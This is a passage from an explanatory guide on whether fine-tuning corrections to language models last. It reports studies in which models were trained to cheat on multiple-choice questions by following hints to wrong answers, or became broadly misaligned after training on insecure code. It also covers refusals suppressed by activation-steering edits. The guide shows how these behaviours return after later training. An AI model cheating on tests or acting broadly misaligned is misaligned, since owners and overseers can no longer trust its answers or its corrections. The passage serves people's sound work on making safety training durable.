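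An owner can't change how a developer pretrained a model. Two models with the same test scores may differ in how much of their earlier training they keep after fine-tuning, so a small trial run on each would reveal more than their published scores.

### Corrections that last

An owner may also need to know whether a correction will last. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints to wrong answers. They corrected the models using several methods, then trained them on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table shows the share of questions on which a hint made GPT-OSS-20B switch from a correct answer to the wrong one the hint suggested.

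| Correction method | After correction | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% |

PEARL is a variant of reinforcement learning that starts some of the model's answers partway through an old cheating response and rewards the model for recovering. The idea comes from the finding that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of a reply.

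Unrelated training weakened the correction and roughly doubled the cheating rates, but they stayed far below the 70.3% of the model trained to cheat and below the 26.1% of the original model. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate after an SFT correction hardly changed, rising from 3.9% to 4.5%.

The researchers also corrected a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on unrelated reasoning data barely brought the misalignment back, but enough renewed training on the insecure code raised it from 3.8% to 14.8% in the version corrected by SFT. It stayed below 2% in the version corrected by PEARL. However, SFT held up better than PEARL when Qwen3-4B trained on a large amount of new cheating data.

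A low rate of the unwanted behavior right after correction therefore only partly predicts how the model will behave later. If the firm trains its model to stop giving legal advice, it should test that limit again after any further training, even training on an unrelated topic such as shipping procedures.

### When the weights stay changed but the behaviour returns

Some researchers change a behaviour by editing the weights directly instead of training on examples. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether these edits survive ordinary fine-tuning. In five assistant models, one edit suppressed refusals and another shortened answers.

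Supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 69% of the first edit's effect, although only about one training example in a thousand contained a refusal. Across all the runs, however, training reversed an average of only 0.4% of the edit itself. The models had learned to produce the old behaviour in a different way. They presumably still had most of what refusing requires, so they had little to relearn.

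The shorter answers lasted better overall, though two models from outside the Llama family lost most or all of the effect, while three Llama models kept all of it. Glass and colleagues argue that whether a behaviour returns depends on how strongly the new data favours it, not on the edits being fragile in general. In a separate setup with reinforcement learning and different data, both edits kept nearly all of their effect.

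A removed behaviour can also return when later fine-tuning reverses the edit. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that had learned logical clauses and then had one clause removed. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring it back, and the weights involved moved almost directly back along the path of the removal. These networks are far simpler than a language model, which may explain why the edit was reversed here but stayed in place in the other case. Because a behaviour can return either way, an owner can't tell from the weights alone whether it will.

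### When the owner trains again

Training the model again can also weaken the changes its owner made earlier. If a firm teaches its model a house style and a few new refusals this year, then trains it on new support tickets next year, the second round can weaken those refusals just as the first weakened the developer's. The owner's changes may be more fragile than the developer's because they come last, from a small corpus, and have no support from pretraining.

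The safest course is probably to keep the original corpus and train a fresh copy of the starting model on the old and new data together. This avoids stacking one round of training on another, and an owner whose provider retires the underlying model will have to start over anyway. If the firm continues from its existing model instead, it should mix in some of last year's examples, especially the refusals (a technique called replay). In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, safety examples equal to 5% of the new data were enough to restore what chemistry training had weakened. Feng and colleagues found that using replay and dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) while teaching a new skill also made the skill last longer.

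What the model retains depends on which examples are replayed. Replaying general requests with the starting model's answers may speed up the loss of the aunt's voice, so the family needs to replay her messages to keep it.

Further training is also a poor way to remove the cousin's messages. Even if the family trains the model on other text until it stops repeating her secrets, they may still be stored in the model, and later training on something unrelated could cause it to repeat them again.
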